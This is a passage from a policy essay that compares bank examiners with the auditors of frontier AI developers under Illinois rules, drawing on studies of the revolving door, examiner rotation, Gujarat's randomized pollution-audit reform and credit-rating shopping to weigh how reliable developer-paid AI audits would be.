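The evidence for capture does concern conduct, but it always allows another explanation. This is true of German supervisors' gentle treatment of large banks and the OTS's gentle treatment of Washington Mutual. In the data of Beyhaghi and colleagues, bad loans rose after unexpectedly lenient ratings, which friendliness could explain, but so could ordinary error. None of these studies isolates the effect of examiners' dependence on the bank for information.

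An economist who could add later jobs to the data on individual lead examiners used in *Noisy Experts?* could check whether examiners were more lenient toward the banks that later hired them than toward other banks, and more lenient than their colleagues were toward the same banks. The FDIC's survey of departing staff now collects some of the necessary information. Until someone does this study, there isn't enough evidence to say flatly that bank examiners are captured, though the research on the revolving door doesn't rule it out.

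### A small pool of AI evaluators

Illinois auditors will need experts in frontier model safety. Many of these experts will probably have learned the field at a developer, and many will be able to get a job at one. Staff may therefore move between AI auditors and developers more often than between bank supervisors and banks.

If the evidence from banks applies to AI, the hope of a job with a developer will not make evaluators lenient in general. Developers want to hire people who can find dangerous behavior in a model, so a reputation for missing it would hurt an evaluator's chances. Evaluators may instead favor elaborate tests that only specialists can run. This prediction deserves moderate confidence, because an examiner who offends one bank has thousands of other possible employers, while an evaluator who offends one frontier developer may lose a sixth of the market.

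Recent employment at the audited developer is more worrying, although the European evidence for this concern is thin. A former employee may have helped design the controls under review and may still own shares in the company. A one-year ban on auditing a former employer, like the FDIC's, would have little downside, except that experts are so scarce that some audits might not have enough people who understand the models.

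The safest prediction is that government agencies that evaluate AI will lose staff quickly. Regulators lose people in booms, with the best educated leaving soonest, and the AI boom is bigger than most. The largest developers will probably hire the most capable of those who leave. An agency whose experts stay for two years may miss problems even if it favors no one.

The Illinois rules make it possible to test the rest, because audit reports must name the people who worked on them. If developers leave those names in the published copies, researchers can trace the auditors' later careers through online profiles, as Lucca and colleagues did for bank regulators. One prediction is that lead auditors whom a developer later hires will have listed about as many material deviations in its audits as other lead auditors did. Another is that teams with recent employees of the developer will list fewer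 than teams without them. If an auditor's last report before joining the developer were markedly more lenient, that would count heavily against the first prediction. Nobody has yet produced evidence of this kind for banks.

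## Does rotating examiners make supervision more reliable?

Rotation probably makes people more candid about problems they would rather not report, but it doesn't make their verdicts more consistent. Hardly any studies have tested this on bank examiners. The best evidence comes from a study of loan officers at a commercial bank, who rated borrowers more honestly when they expected a colleague to take over soon. Studies of the accountants who audit banks have produced conflicting results.

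### Agencies, examiners and case managers

Economists and officials use "rotation" for quite different arrangements. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal and colleagues use it for state and federal agencies taking turns examining a bank, which changes the institution that rates the bank and shifts the rating by about a tenth of a grade on average. Examiner rotation keeps the same agency but gives the bank a new lead examiner. An agency can also rotate the managers who oversee a bank's file from the office. These managers rarely visit the bank, but they review the examiners' reports and may deal with the bank's executives for longer than any examiner does.

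In a November 2024 review of how the federal agencies follow up on problems at banks, GAO set out most of the current limits.

| Agency | Position | Longest time with one bank |
|---|---|---|
| OCC | Lead examiner, large bank | 5 years |
| Federal Reserve | Main contact for a large or foreign banking organization | Generally 5 years |
| FDIC | Lead examiner, large bank | 5 years |
| FDIC | Lead examiner, small bank | 2 consecutive examinations |
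| FDIC | Case manager | No limit |

The FDIC's rotation limit for small banks looks much stricter than its limit for large banks, and it does allow examiners far fewer hours with a bank, because only large banks have examiners all year.

The OCC extended rotation to more of its staff after critics faulted it for missing problems such as the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan Chase. Its head, Thomas Curry, invited supervisors from other countries to review its work. They advised moving examiners out of the largest banks, especially those who had worked there for more than five years, according to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*. In 2014 the OCC adopted a five-year rotation schedule for examiners working inside large banks. Curry said rotation would bring "a fresh and broader perspective" to each examination (Federal Financial Analytics' *OCC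 to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*).

### The dispute over the FDIC's case managers

An FDIC case manager works in a regional office and is a bank's main point of contact with the agency. The case manager plans the bank's supervision, reviews its examination reports and draws up programs to correct its problems. The FDIC's rotation rule covers staff who lead examinations and regularly work on site, so the agency does not apply it to case managers.

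GAO interviewed 109 examiners at the three agencies. Some at the FDIC said managers had changed or deleted important findings without asking them. One lead examiner learned of the deletions only when the final report went to the bank. Another team said management had added a violation without explaining it or leaving any evidence in the working papers. Examiners at two banks also described biased behavior by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may have been inappropriate.

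The FDIC already expected case managers to discuss significant changes with the lead examiner, so some of these accounts describe people ignoring a rule. The OCC and the Federal Reserve went further for large banks, holding formal meetings where managers, examiners and specialists discussed the findings.

GAO recommended that the FDIC adopt a similar procedure and consider rotating the case managers of its largest banks. The FDIC generally agreed to the procedure but rejected rotation. It argued that case managers themselves guard against capture and inconsistency, that they rarely work on site, and that the other agencies have no equivalent job. It also objected that some findings appeared to rest only on interviews. GAO had promised the examiners anonymity, partly because some feared retaliation, so the FDIC could not check the details.

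A manager who overrules an examiner may be correcting an unusually harsh or lenient rating, and GAO did not show that long-serving case managers interfered more than new ones. But if only the lead examiners rotate, the case manager will have the longest relationship with the bank, and can change what the examiners write.

On 8 June 2026, GAO wrote to the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, that the recommendation on rotation was still open (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). The FDIC has meanwhile adopted procedures for consulting the examination team, which address the examiners' most concrete complaint and somewhat weaken the case for a rotation rule.

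### What a direct test would need

Nobody seems to have published a study that could show whether rotation improves ratings. Such a study would have to compare similar banks that changed examiners at different times for reasons unrelated to the banks' health, and it would need an outcome that showed which ratings had been right. GAO based its recommendation on the general principle that rotating staff in key positions limits the influence of any one person.

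Researchers have mostly used rotation as a research tool or tried to avoid it. Agarwal and colleagues used it to measure how much examiners differ, which can't show whether ratings would be better or worse if examiners stayed longer. In *Supervision as Information Production*, a presentation of their study, Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026) list the absence of complications from rotation as one reason they studied bank holding companies.

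Researchers could use the FDIC's limit of two consecutive examinations to test whether examiners protect their earlier ratings. They could compare an examiner's second rating of a small bank with the rating a successor gives at the next visit. If examiners do protect their ratings, successors should downgrade banks more often than examiners on a second visit do, even when the banks' figures have changed by the same amount.

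### Loan officers who expected a successor

The closest well-designed study is of a bank's own loan officers. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) used the internal records of a large multinational bank in Argentina from 1997 to 2004 to follow 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms that borrowed from the bank. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its creditworthiness every month. The bank's policy was to move a firm to another officer after about three years.

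An officer who reports that a borrower is in trouble reveals that she backed a bad borrower, but also that she was alert enough to notice. Hertzberg and colleagues describe the choice with two probabilities. A skilled officer's borrower turns out sound with probability p, and an unskilled officer's with probability 1 − p. If the borrower is in trouble, a skilled officer notices with probability q, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − q. If the bank starts out thinking that an officer is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, its odds that she is skilled after she reports a problem are

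odds = q(1 − p) / p(1 − q)

These odds are worse than even whenever p is greater than q, so officers hide bad news if lending well is better evidence of skill than spotting trouble.

An officer's successor has no reason to hide the officer's bad loans, and this changes the officer's choice. In the invented example below, p is 0.70 and q is 0.65.

| What the officer does | What happens next | Bank's estimate that she is skilled |
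|---|---|---|
| Reports the problem | | 44% |
| Hides it | Nobody takes over | 50% |
| Hides it | A successor finds it | 19% |
| Hides it | A successor misses it | 59% |

The last figure is above 50 percent because a bank that expects candor treats silence as a good sign. If nobody takes over from the officer, she does better by hiding the problem. If her successor finds half of all problems, hiding leaves her at 39 percent on average, so she does better by reporting it. But if successors found only one problem in four, hiding would average 46 percent and she would hide it again, so rotation improves candor only if successors are good at finding problems.

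The officers' behavior fits this account. For the first two and a half years, an officer had less than a 5 percent chance each month of losing a given firm to a colleague. Of the relationships that reached 34 months, 58 percent ended within the next three months. The timing depended on when the relationship had started, not on the firm's health, so officers could predict it. Hertzberg and colleagues compared the officers' ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms in the same month. The table shows how much more likely firms rated 2 were to default within a year than firms rated 1, the best grade, after accounting for the other banks' ratings.

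| When the officer gave the rating | Extra default risk at firms rated 2 |
|---|---|
| End of the first year | 20 percentage points |
| End of the second year | None |
| End of the third year | 28 percentage points |

By the end of the second year, whether an officer rated a firm 1 or 2 added no information to other banks' ratings. Officers had been giving good grades to firms that were likely to default, and they downgraded those firms as the handover approached. Hertzberg and colleagues found no such pattern in a second rating, which a computer calculated from verifiable data that officers could not easily manipulate. Officers who ended up keeping their firms became just as candid as those who lost them, so the prospect of a handover was enough to produce the change.

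The bank's treatment of its officers explains their caution. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year later managed about 15 percent fewer firms. The penalty was several times larger for officers whose successors exposed the bad news, while a new officer who reported it within six months of taking over faced no penalty. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, who presumably had established reputations.

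This is strong evidence about one bank, but examiners, unlike loan officers, don't make the loans they judge. The closest equivalent for an examiner is her own previous rating, since sharply downgrading the bank may suggest that she missed something at the last visit. She probably has less reason to hide problems than a loan officer does, so rotation should also have a smaller effect on examiners. The study can't show whether three years is the best interval. Hertzberg and colleagues infer that more frequent handovers would have been costly, because the bank put up with poor-quality ratings in the middle of each relationship.

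### Audit partners who stay

The accountants who audit banks are more like examiners, because they judge figures that someone else produced. An audit firm puts one partner in charge of each client, and US law requires that partner to give up a public company's audit after five years. Bank holding companies confidentially report the partner's name to the Federal Reserve, and two teams of researchers have used these names to study what happens as partners stay longer with a client.

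Bhat, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Audit Partners and Loan Loss Provisioning*, examined 2,455 pairings of partners and companies from 2006 to 2019. The loan-loss allowance, the money a bank sets aside against bad loans, grew with the partner's time on the audit, especially at public companies and at companies with less than $10 billion in assets. At the smaller companies the pattern also held after the financial crisis, though it was weaker without partners who had stayed for more than five years. Bhat and colleagues think partners scrutinize a bank more closely as they get to know it.

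Gopalan, Imdieke and colleagues (2021), in *Audit Partner Tenure and Accounting Estimate Quality*, used the same kind of confidential data for 2010 to 2019 and found the opposite. Allowances were 2.45 percent higher in a partner's first two years than later. The early allowances also matched later loan losses more closely, which supports the idea that a newcomer takes a fresh look. Early allowances were higher at public banks than at private banks but no more accurate, so some new partners may have favored higher allowances because they were nervous about inspections.

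Gopalan and colleagues have the better test of rotation, because they compared the same partner at the same bank across years. Bhat and colleagues controlled for the company, the year and the audit firm, but not for the partner, so differences between partners could affect their result. Gopalan and colleagues also checked the allowances against later losses, which matters because a larger allowance is not necessarily a better one. But the effect they found is small, and Bhat and colleagues cite a study of large non-financial companies that found no significant change in audit quality over a partner's tenure. This evidence gives little reason to expect much from rotating partners within a firm.

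### When experienced examiners leave

Examiners can change through unplanned staff losses as well as planned rotation. *Banks Start Fresh Amid Regulatory Turnover* (Alix, 2026) describes a report by the FDIC's inspector general, which found that the agency lost 20 percent of its staff in 2025, largely through government cuts and retirements. More than a quarter of the staff became eligible to retire in 2025, and 17 percent are eligible in 2026. These figures cover the whole agency, not only its examiners.

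In a 2026 survey, 35 percent of bank leaders felt that their latest examiner was less experienced than those in previous years, as did 42 percent of leaders at FDIC-supervised banks. Bankers aren't neutral judges of examiners, and an examiner who asks basic questions may be taking the fresh look that rotation is meant to provide. The advice banks now receive is more worrying. One consultant told Alix that banks should treat every examination as the examiner's first visit and prepare a narrative of significant developments since the last examination. An examiner who relied on that narrative would learn the bank's history mainly from the bank itself.

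An agency loses much less knowledge when it rotates examiners than when one retires, because the previous examiner still works there and can brief her successor. Retirement also gives an examiner little reason to be candid, because the agency can't penalize her once she has left, and an inexperienced successor is less likely to find what she omitted.

Agencies can preserve some of what an examiner knows when that examiner rotates off a bank. The foreign supervisors who reviewed the OCC in 2013 suggested using staff close to retirement as mentors (OCC 2013). In August 2025 the FDIC told GAO that it had built systems to track examiners' recommendations to banks, which it had not previously tracked centrally. A successor can now see more easily what the bank has promised to fix. These systems preserve much less of the soft information that examiners pick up on site.

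Rotation therefore probably does more good than harm at large banks, where close relationships are more likely and the rest of the team stays when its leader moves. The case is weaker at small banks, because an examiner who visits for a few weeks has less chance to grow close to the managers, and much of what she learned about them may be lost when a colleague takes over. The FDIC's limit of two examinations at small banks may be too strict, although nobody has measured its effect.

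### Why rotation doesn't reduce noise

Suppose 100 banks all deserve a rating of 2, and each has five examinations. At the 4.2 percent error rate Agarwal and colleagues estimated, about 21 of the 500 ratings will be an undeserved 3 or worse. If every bank kept the same examiner, and the examiner's habits never changed, about four banks would get all 21 bad ratings. If every bank got a new examiner each time, there would still be about 21 bad ratings, but about 19 banks would get at least one.

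Rotation does make a bank's average rating more accurate. If σ is the spread in toughness between examiners, the typical error in a bank's average rating after n examinations is

σ without rotation, and σ/√n with a new examiner each time

With a spread of 0.135 of a grade between examiners, rotating them over four examinations cuts the error in a bank's average rating from 0.135 to about 0.07. That is fairer to banks, but supervisors act on the latest rating, not the average. A bank that wrongly gets a 3 may cut its lending long before the next examiner corrects the mistake. Rotation also makes ratings less stable, because they can change with the examiner even when the bank's condition has not.

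Rotation can still help an agency reduce noise, because it lets the agency measure it. The agency could compare its examiners as Agarwal and colleagues did, then retrain those with the most unusual ratings or give their ratings a second review.

Audit firms' common training and quality controls may already limit differences between partners. Bhat and colleagues found that knowing which partner led an audit explained only about 1.5 to 3.8 percent more of the variation in loan-loss figures, and they could detect no differences between partners after the financial crisis. They credit the firms' training and controls, though firms also match partners to clients, which could hide some differences.

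### Rotation rules for AI auditors

Legislators who worry about auditors growing too close to AI developers may want developers to change auditors every few years. A rotation rule could apply to the lead auditor or to the whole firm, and the difference matters a great deal when few firms are qualified.

Suppose three firms can audit a frontier developer, and the law makes each developer change firms every three years. If one of the three has sold the developer safety advice, it may be ineligible, leaving only one possible successor. Each firm would know that a rival will soon inspect its work, which should encourage candor, but also that it will soon inspect the rival's work, which would give both a reason to overlook each other's omissions. The developer could also legally shop for a lenient auditor at each change. It would have to explain its systems to a new auditor every three years,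 much as banks now do with inexperienced examiners.

Requiring AI developers to change audit firms will probably make audits less reliable until at least five or six independent firms can do the work. Requiring a firm to change its lead auditor is safer and should make audits slightly more candid, provided the successor is equally expert and has no reason to protect a colleague. The firm would keep its knowledge of the developer, but also any lasting tendency to be strict or lenient.

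A random second audit might achieve more with fewer people, since the Argentine loan officers became candid even when no handover followed. A state could pick one developer each year and have public evaluators or another firm repeat part of its audit. But with six developers, each auditor would face only a one-in-six chance of a second audit. In the example above, that chance would be too low to deter auditors from hiding a problem, so the penalty for an exposed omission would have to be much larger.

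If a legislature requires developers to change audit firms, the firms' reports will show whether the rule works. New firms will probably list fewer material deviations than their predecessors about as often as they list more, because the change will mostly replace one firm's habits with another's. That prediction is wrong if new firms list more in at least two-thirds of the handovers and the developers' conduct has not obviously worsened, since this would mean that rotation is uncovering problems the previous auditors left out.

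## Where does the comparison between bank examiners and AI auditors break down?

The biggest difference is that developers will hire and pay most AI auditors. In other industries, that arrangement has produced errors on a much larger scale than economists have found in bank examinations. There are also few AI developers, their worst failures are rare, AI safety has few agreed measures, and auditors can seldom order a developer to change anything. Most of these differences make predictions drawn from banks too optimistic, but some make them too pessimistic.

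### Auditors hired by the company they judge

Banks pay for some of their supervision through fees, and a few have changed charters to get a more lenient agency. But a bank can't dismiss an examiner whose rating it dislikes or ask several examiners for quotes. The bank studies don't cover auditors who need the client's approval to be hired again. The best evidence on them comes from factory audits.

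*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with private pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

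The formal safeguards achieved little. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that its review of them was mostly a formality.

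The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants in a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010 and left the others under the old system. The scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges that did not compete with these auditors repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
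- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The table compares the auditors' reports with the colleges' findings for all pollutants combined.

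| Readings within the legal limit | Old system | Reformed scheme |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| According to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Overstatement | 29 points | 5 points |

About two thirds of the illegal readings did not appear in the auditors' reports under the old system, compared with about one in seven under the reformed scheme. The invented figures also tended to fall just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system were at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent of the back-checks.

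Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they were assigned to a plant than when the plant hired them. The old system's main problem was therefore its incentives, not a few dishonest firms.

Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the reformed scheme was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 percent. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme readings are capped, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

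Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, because accurate reports changed behavior only where they were likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70 percent of cases when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

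The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because without back-checks auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing figures, and without random assignment they could still win clients through a reputation for leniency. Gujarat's regulator adopted the reform in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organization that evaluates development programs, and software now assigns auditors at random across the state.

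AI audits should not turn out as badly as Gujarat's old system, because an auditor of a frontier developer will have a public reputation to protect and the developer must publish a summary of the report. Duflo and colleagues also expect reputation to work better in markets with few audit firms, though they add that recent American history shows it isn't enough by itself. The most relevant finding is that Gujarat's formal safeguards failed. The state certified auditors, limited repeat engagements and threatened disqualification, which resembles much of what reformers now propose for AI audits, but most violations still went unreported.

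### Issuers who shop for credit ratings

Credit rating agencies resemble AI auditors more closely than pollution auditors do, because the agencies are few and well known and make complex judgments. Companies that sell bonds usually pay the agencies that rate those bonds.

Kronlund (2020), in *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?*, estimated how generously each agency rates each company's bonds compared with other agencies. New bonds were more likely to carry ratings from agencies that were generous to that company, especially if the bond had only one rating. Issuers also often delayed a less favorable rating until they had sold the bond. Both effects were strongest for complex bonds that are hard to rate. The generous ratings were less accurate, since bonds that carried them were more likely to be downgraded and to default.

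Maehlmann's *Do bond issuers shop for a better credit rating?* found similar behavior. Companies with an extra incentive to press Fitch for a better rating were more likely to ask Fitch for a rating in addition to those from Moody's and S&P.

Rating shopping does limited damage in the bond market because buyers notice inflated ratings. Kronlund found that investors demanded higher interest on bonds with inflated ratings. Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, found the same when the issuer-paid rating was higher than the investor-paid one. Investors have money at stake and can compare several agencies' ratings of thousands of bonds. People who might suffer from an AI accident don't buy the audit, may never have dealt with the developer, and will normally see one opinion from one firm. Shopping for AI auditors is therefore likely to do more harm than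 shopping for credit ratings.

Bank studies are much too optimistic about the reliability of auditors hired by their clients. Examiners who differ by chance might wrongly fail a sound bank about 4 percent of the time. Gujarat's hired auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points, and their errors nearly always favored the client. The two figures measure different things, but the direction of the errors matters more than their size, because errors that go both ways partly cancel over several audits, while errors that always favor the client add up.

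### Too few developers to catch a lenient auditor

Economists could measure examiners' habits because they had 13,020 examinations to compare. Audits of frontier developers will produce perhaps six verdicts a year.

Suppose two audit firms each carry out three audits a year for five years, and equally good developers fail 5 percent of the time with one firm and 25 percent with the other. A standard statistical test on the 15 verdicts from each firm would detect this large difference in strictness only about one time in six. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, each firm would have to complete 50 to 60 audits, which would take 17 to 20 years. Even then, the comparison would be fair only if developers were assigned to firms at random.

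Comparing individual tests would work better than comparing verdicts. Gujarat's colleges repeated single readings rather than whole audits. An AI auditor may run hundreds of tests on a model, so a state could have someone else repeat a random fifth of them in every audit. Within a year or two, that would provide enough data to tell whether a firm's results were reliable, but it would not help with judgments such as whether a safety committee has real authority.

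A small industry also has advantages. Bank supervisors can't station full-time staff at thousands of community banks, but a public body could station them at six AI developers. Two auditors can also run the same test on identical copies of a model, whereas a bank changes slightly between examiners' visits a month apart. Predictions based on banks therefore overstate how easily anyone could detect unreliable auditors and somewhat understate how closely auditors could look.

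### Disasters too rare to expose mistakes

When examiners are too lenient, some of the banks fail, and researchers can look back at the ratings the examiners gave them. Hundreds of American banks have failed since 2000. The disasters that AI safety laws are meant to prevent may not happen for years, even if the precautions are poor, so researchers may have no similar record for judging AI auditors.

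A clean record over a short period is weak evidence that auditors are competent. Suppose that six developers go five years without a catastrophe, or 30 developer-years. Even if each developer had a 9.5 percent chance of causing one every year, which is far too high a risk, there would still be a 5 percent chance of such a record, and every auditor who had passed those developers would look competent.

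The less serious incidents that developers must report to some states could partly fill the gap, as late loan payments do for banks between failures. But a developer that monitors its models poorly will notice and report fewer incidents, so an auditor who overlooked the poor monitoring could end up with a better record than one who caught it.

AI auditors will also get lopsided feedback, because developers will complain about unfairly harsh reports, and may hire another auditor, but nobody will complain about unfairly generous ones. Bank failures and losses to the insurance fund eventually push bank supervisors to be stricter. AI auditors will face pressure mainly from developers, so their standards are likely to drift toward leniency for longer than bank supervisors' standards did before the crises of 2008 and 2023.

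### Measuring safety without an agreed yardstick

Bank examiners start from a Call Report, which uses the same definitions of capital, income and overdue loans for every bank. AI auditors have nothing comparable. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that standards and evaluation methods for frontier AI are still at an early stage, and that outside checks mostly cover narrow technical questions, such as whether a model has a particular dangerous ability. They found little evidence of outside checks on a developer's management or on whether it follows its own safety framework, which is most of what the Illinois audits will cover.

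Gomez and colleagues compare three kinds of audit. Their ratings are reasoned judgments, not measurements.

| What the auditor examines | Example | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Can users get around its refusals? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Would monitoring detect misuse? | Moderately | Medium |
| Governance | Can the safety committee stop a release? | Slowly | Low |

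An AI audit's findings about the model itself go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to defeat its safeguards. Gomez and colleagues cite roughly 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit could miss two or three releases. Bank examinations every 12 or 18 months are tolerable because a bank's loans usually last for years.

AI auditors' findings about governance stay relevant longest, but two auditors are more likely to reach different conclusions. These findings resemble the management rating, on which bank examiners are particularly likely to disagree. Tests of a model are the easiest findings for someone else to repeat, but they go out of date soonest.

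Bank accounts aren't fully reliable either, and failing banks often report their losses late, so the contrast with AI is smaller than it looks. Still, everyone agrees on what bank accounts are supposed to measure. Until there is similar agreement about AI, auditors are likely to disagree more than bank examiners do, and the level of disagreement found among examiners is best treated as a lower limit.

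### Reports without orders

Supervisors can order a bank to change, while an AI auditor in Illinois can only recommend improvements. Banks complain that examiners give such orders too freely. In *Reimagining the bank examination process* (2025), PwC, a consulting firm that advises banks, objects to examiners ordering banks to change the default settings of their systems or redesign governance frameworks that already work. It also objects that examiners can in effect use these orders to write new rules without the usual public procedure.

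Because of this difference, the bank evidence overstates the harm a mistaken AI audit would do. An undeserved rating of 3 hurts a bank's borrowers as well as the bank. A developer that wrongly gets a critical report has to explain itself in public and perhaps to its board, but it can keep releasing models.

Evidence from bank examinations overstates the benefits of a correct AI audit verdict. Tough bank ratings changed banks' behavior within a year because the ratings had consequences. In Gujarat, plants moderately above the pollution limit and unlikely to face a serious penalty did not clean up even when their auditors reported the truth.

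Developers also have less reason to shop for a lenient auditor when a bad audit has weak consequences. That incentive would grow if legislators later attached serious penalties to bad audits but still let developers choose their auditors. Under Gujarat's old system, which combined the two, the regulator could close a plant over a bad report, so plants had reason to hire an auditor willing to write a favorable one. Penalties are likely to improve AI safety only if someone other than the developer picks the auditor.

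### Proposals to supervise developers like banks

Some authors want governments to avoid the auditor problem by supervising AI developers directly. Wills argues for this most fully in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision as broad powers to collect information combined with discretion to act on it, and traces its origin to bank supervision.

In his scheme, the law would require companies to accept supervision before doing certain things, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. Supervisors would receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they would mostly spread good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

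Wills argues that rigid rules would soon go out of date, while supervisors could learn as the technology changed. Supervisors could also see unannounced models that a developer uses internally. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision in any industry only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the goal matters enough to justify the risks of official discretion, and where supervision could succeed.

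He also acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that can offer them much higher salaries, use their discretion arbitrarily, expand their remit, obstruct useful products, or become targets for hackers because of the secrets they hold. He thinks careful design can keep these problems manageable.

The bank evidence applies more directly to Wills's proposal than to the Illinois audits, since his supervisors would be public employees who could order changes. It supports him on the important point that examiners learn things a bank's figures don't show. It is less encouraging about arbitrariness, because trained examiners with a common manual still differ enough to change some banks' ratings, and AI supervisors would start without a common manual. The condition that supervision could succeed is also the hardest one to establish for AI, because reliable measures are scarce and expert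 staff are hard to keep during a boom.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a partly similar design, in which the law would cover large AI developers as companies rather than particular models or uses, much as supervisors oversee a whole bank.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that government staff examine the developers and supervise accredited private firms that verify compliance. Developers could choose among accredited firms, but in the final phase the government would assign one firm to each area of risk. The government could also ask a court to halt a dangerous system. Of the American plans, this one is closest to the Gujarat reform. But with only one firm assigned to each risk, the government could not compare two firms on the same question,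 so some overlap would be worth paying for.

### The critics of a government supervisor

The law professor Stavros Gadinis accepts that outsiders must check AI developers but does not trust a federal agency to do it. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), he points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can fire the head of nearly any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. An AI supervisor could then treat the president's friends leniently or his critics harshly.

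The bank studies mostly use data from years when the heads of some banking agencies had more protection from the White House. If political pressure now shapes supervision more than it did then, the older figures understate the problem for any new federal supervisor, as well as for the FDIC and the OCC.

Gadinis wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers and wants auditors to check that the developers meet it. His model is accounting, where an international committee that the profession set up in 1973 wrote standards for decades while remaining, in his words, "a club". A 2001 reform made the standard-setting board independent of the accounting industry, which had funded it. Board members had to work full-time and cut their ties to accounting firms, and a foundation outside their control paid their salaries. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to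 veto appointments to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

A common standard would address the lack of agreed measures, and it would be better than letting each developer write its own framework. But Gujarat already had a standard, with numerical limits for each pollutant and a fixed report format, and its hired auditors still reported false figures. Accounting has the same weakness, since companies choose and pay their auditors. In 2002 the United States had to add an oversight body that decides who may audit public companies and can fine them for poor audits. Gadinis's plan would be more convincing if the board, or another independent body, also assigned the auditors.

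Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the administration was considering a third approach, a body modelled on FINRA, the private organization that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that the success of such a body would depend on its design. Graham Steele is more skeptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026), he concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory organizations can play a narrow part but can't replace public oversight. The OTS's leniency toward Washington Mutual supports his conclusion, and a body funded by fees from six developers would depend on each of them even more than the OTS did on Washington Mutual.

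### Which differences matter most

The table ranks the differences by how much each should reduce confidence in predictions drawn from banks.

| Rank | Difference | How it changes the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer chooses and pays the auditor | Much too optimistic about leniency and shopping |
| 2 | AI safety has few agreed measures | Too optimistic about agreement between auditors |
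| 3 | Disasters are rare | Too optimistic about how soon mistakes come to light |
| 4 | There are only a few developers | Too optimistic about detecting unreliable auditors, slightly too pessimistic about how closely they can look |
| 5 | Auditors can't order changes | Too pessimistic about the cost of harsh mistakes, too optimistic about the benefit of correct findings |

Payment is the first difference to consider between bank examiners and AI auditors because it changes the kind of error. The bank studies mostly measure inconsistency, but an auditor hired by the company it audits also has a steady bias, which greater consistency would not remove. This difference also has the strongest evidence, since a randomized experiment showed that the same audit firms reported differently when clients no longer chose them.

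The lack of agreed measures ranks above the rarity of disasters because it affects every audit from the first year, while the lack of feedback from rare disasters does its damage slowly. The small number of developers ranks lower because repeating individual tests would partly solve the problem. The lack of power to order changes ranks last because its effects work in opposite directions.

If a government assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, the arrangement would be roughly the one banks already have with their fee-funded agencies. The first difference would then shrink, and the lack of agreed measures would become the main reason for caution.

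## What have the first audits of algorithms and AI models shown?

The first audits of algorithms support the prediction that auditors will apply the same rule differently, and in one clear case a company replaced a critical auditor with a gentler one. These audits are only a partial test, because the Illinois audits of frontier developers have not begun. The evidence so far comes from a New York City law on hiring software, audits of Europe's largest online platforms, joint tests of AI models by government institutes, and a few studies of how often evaluators agree.

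### Hiring software in New York City

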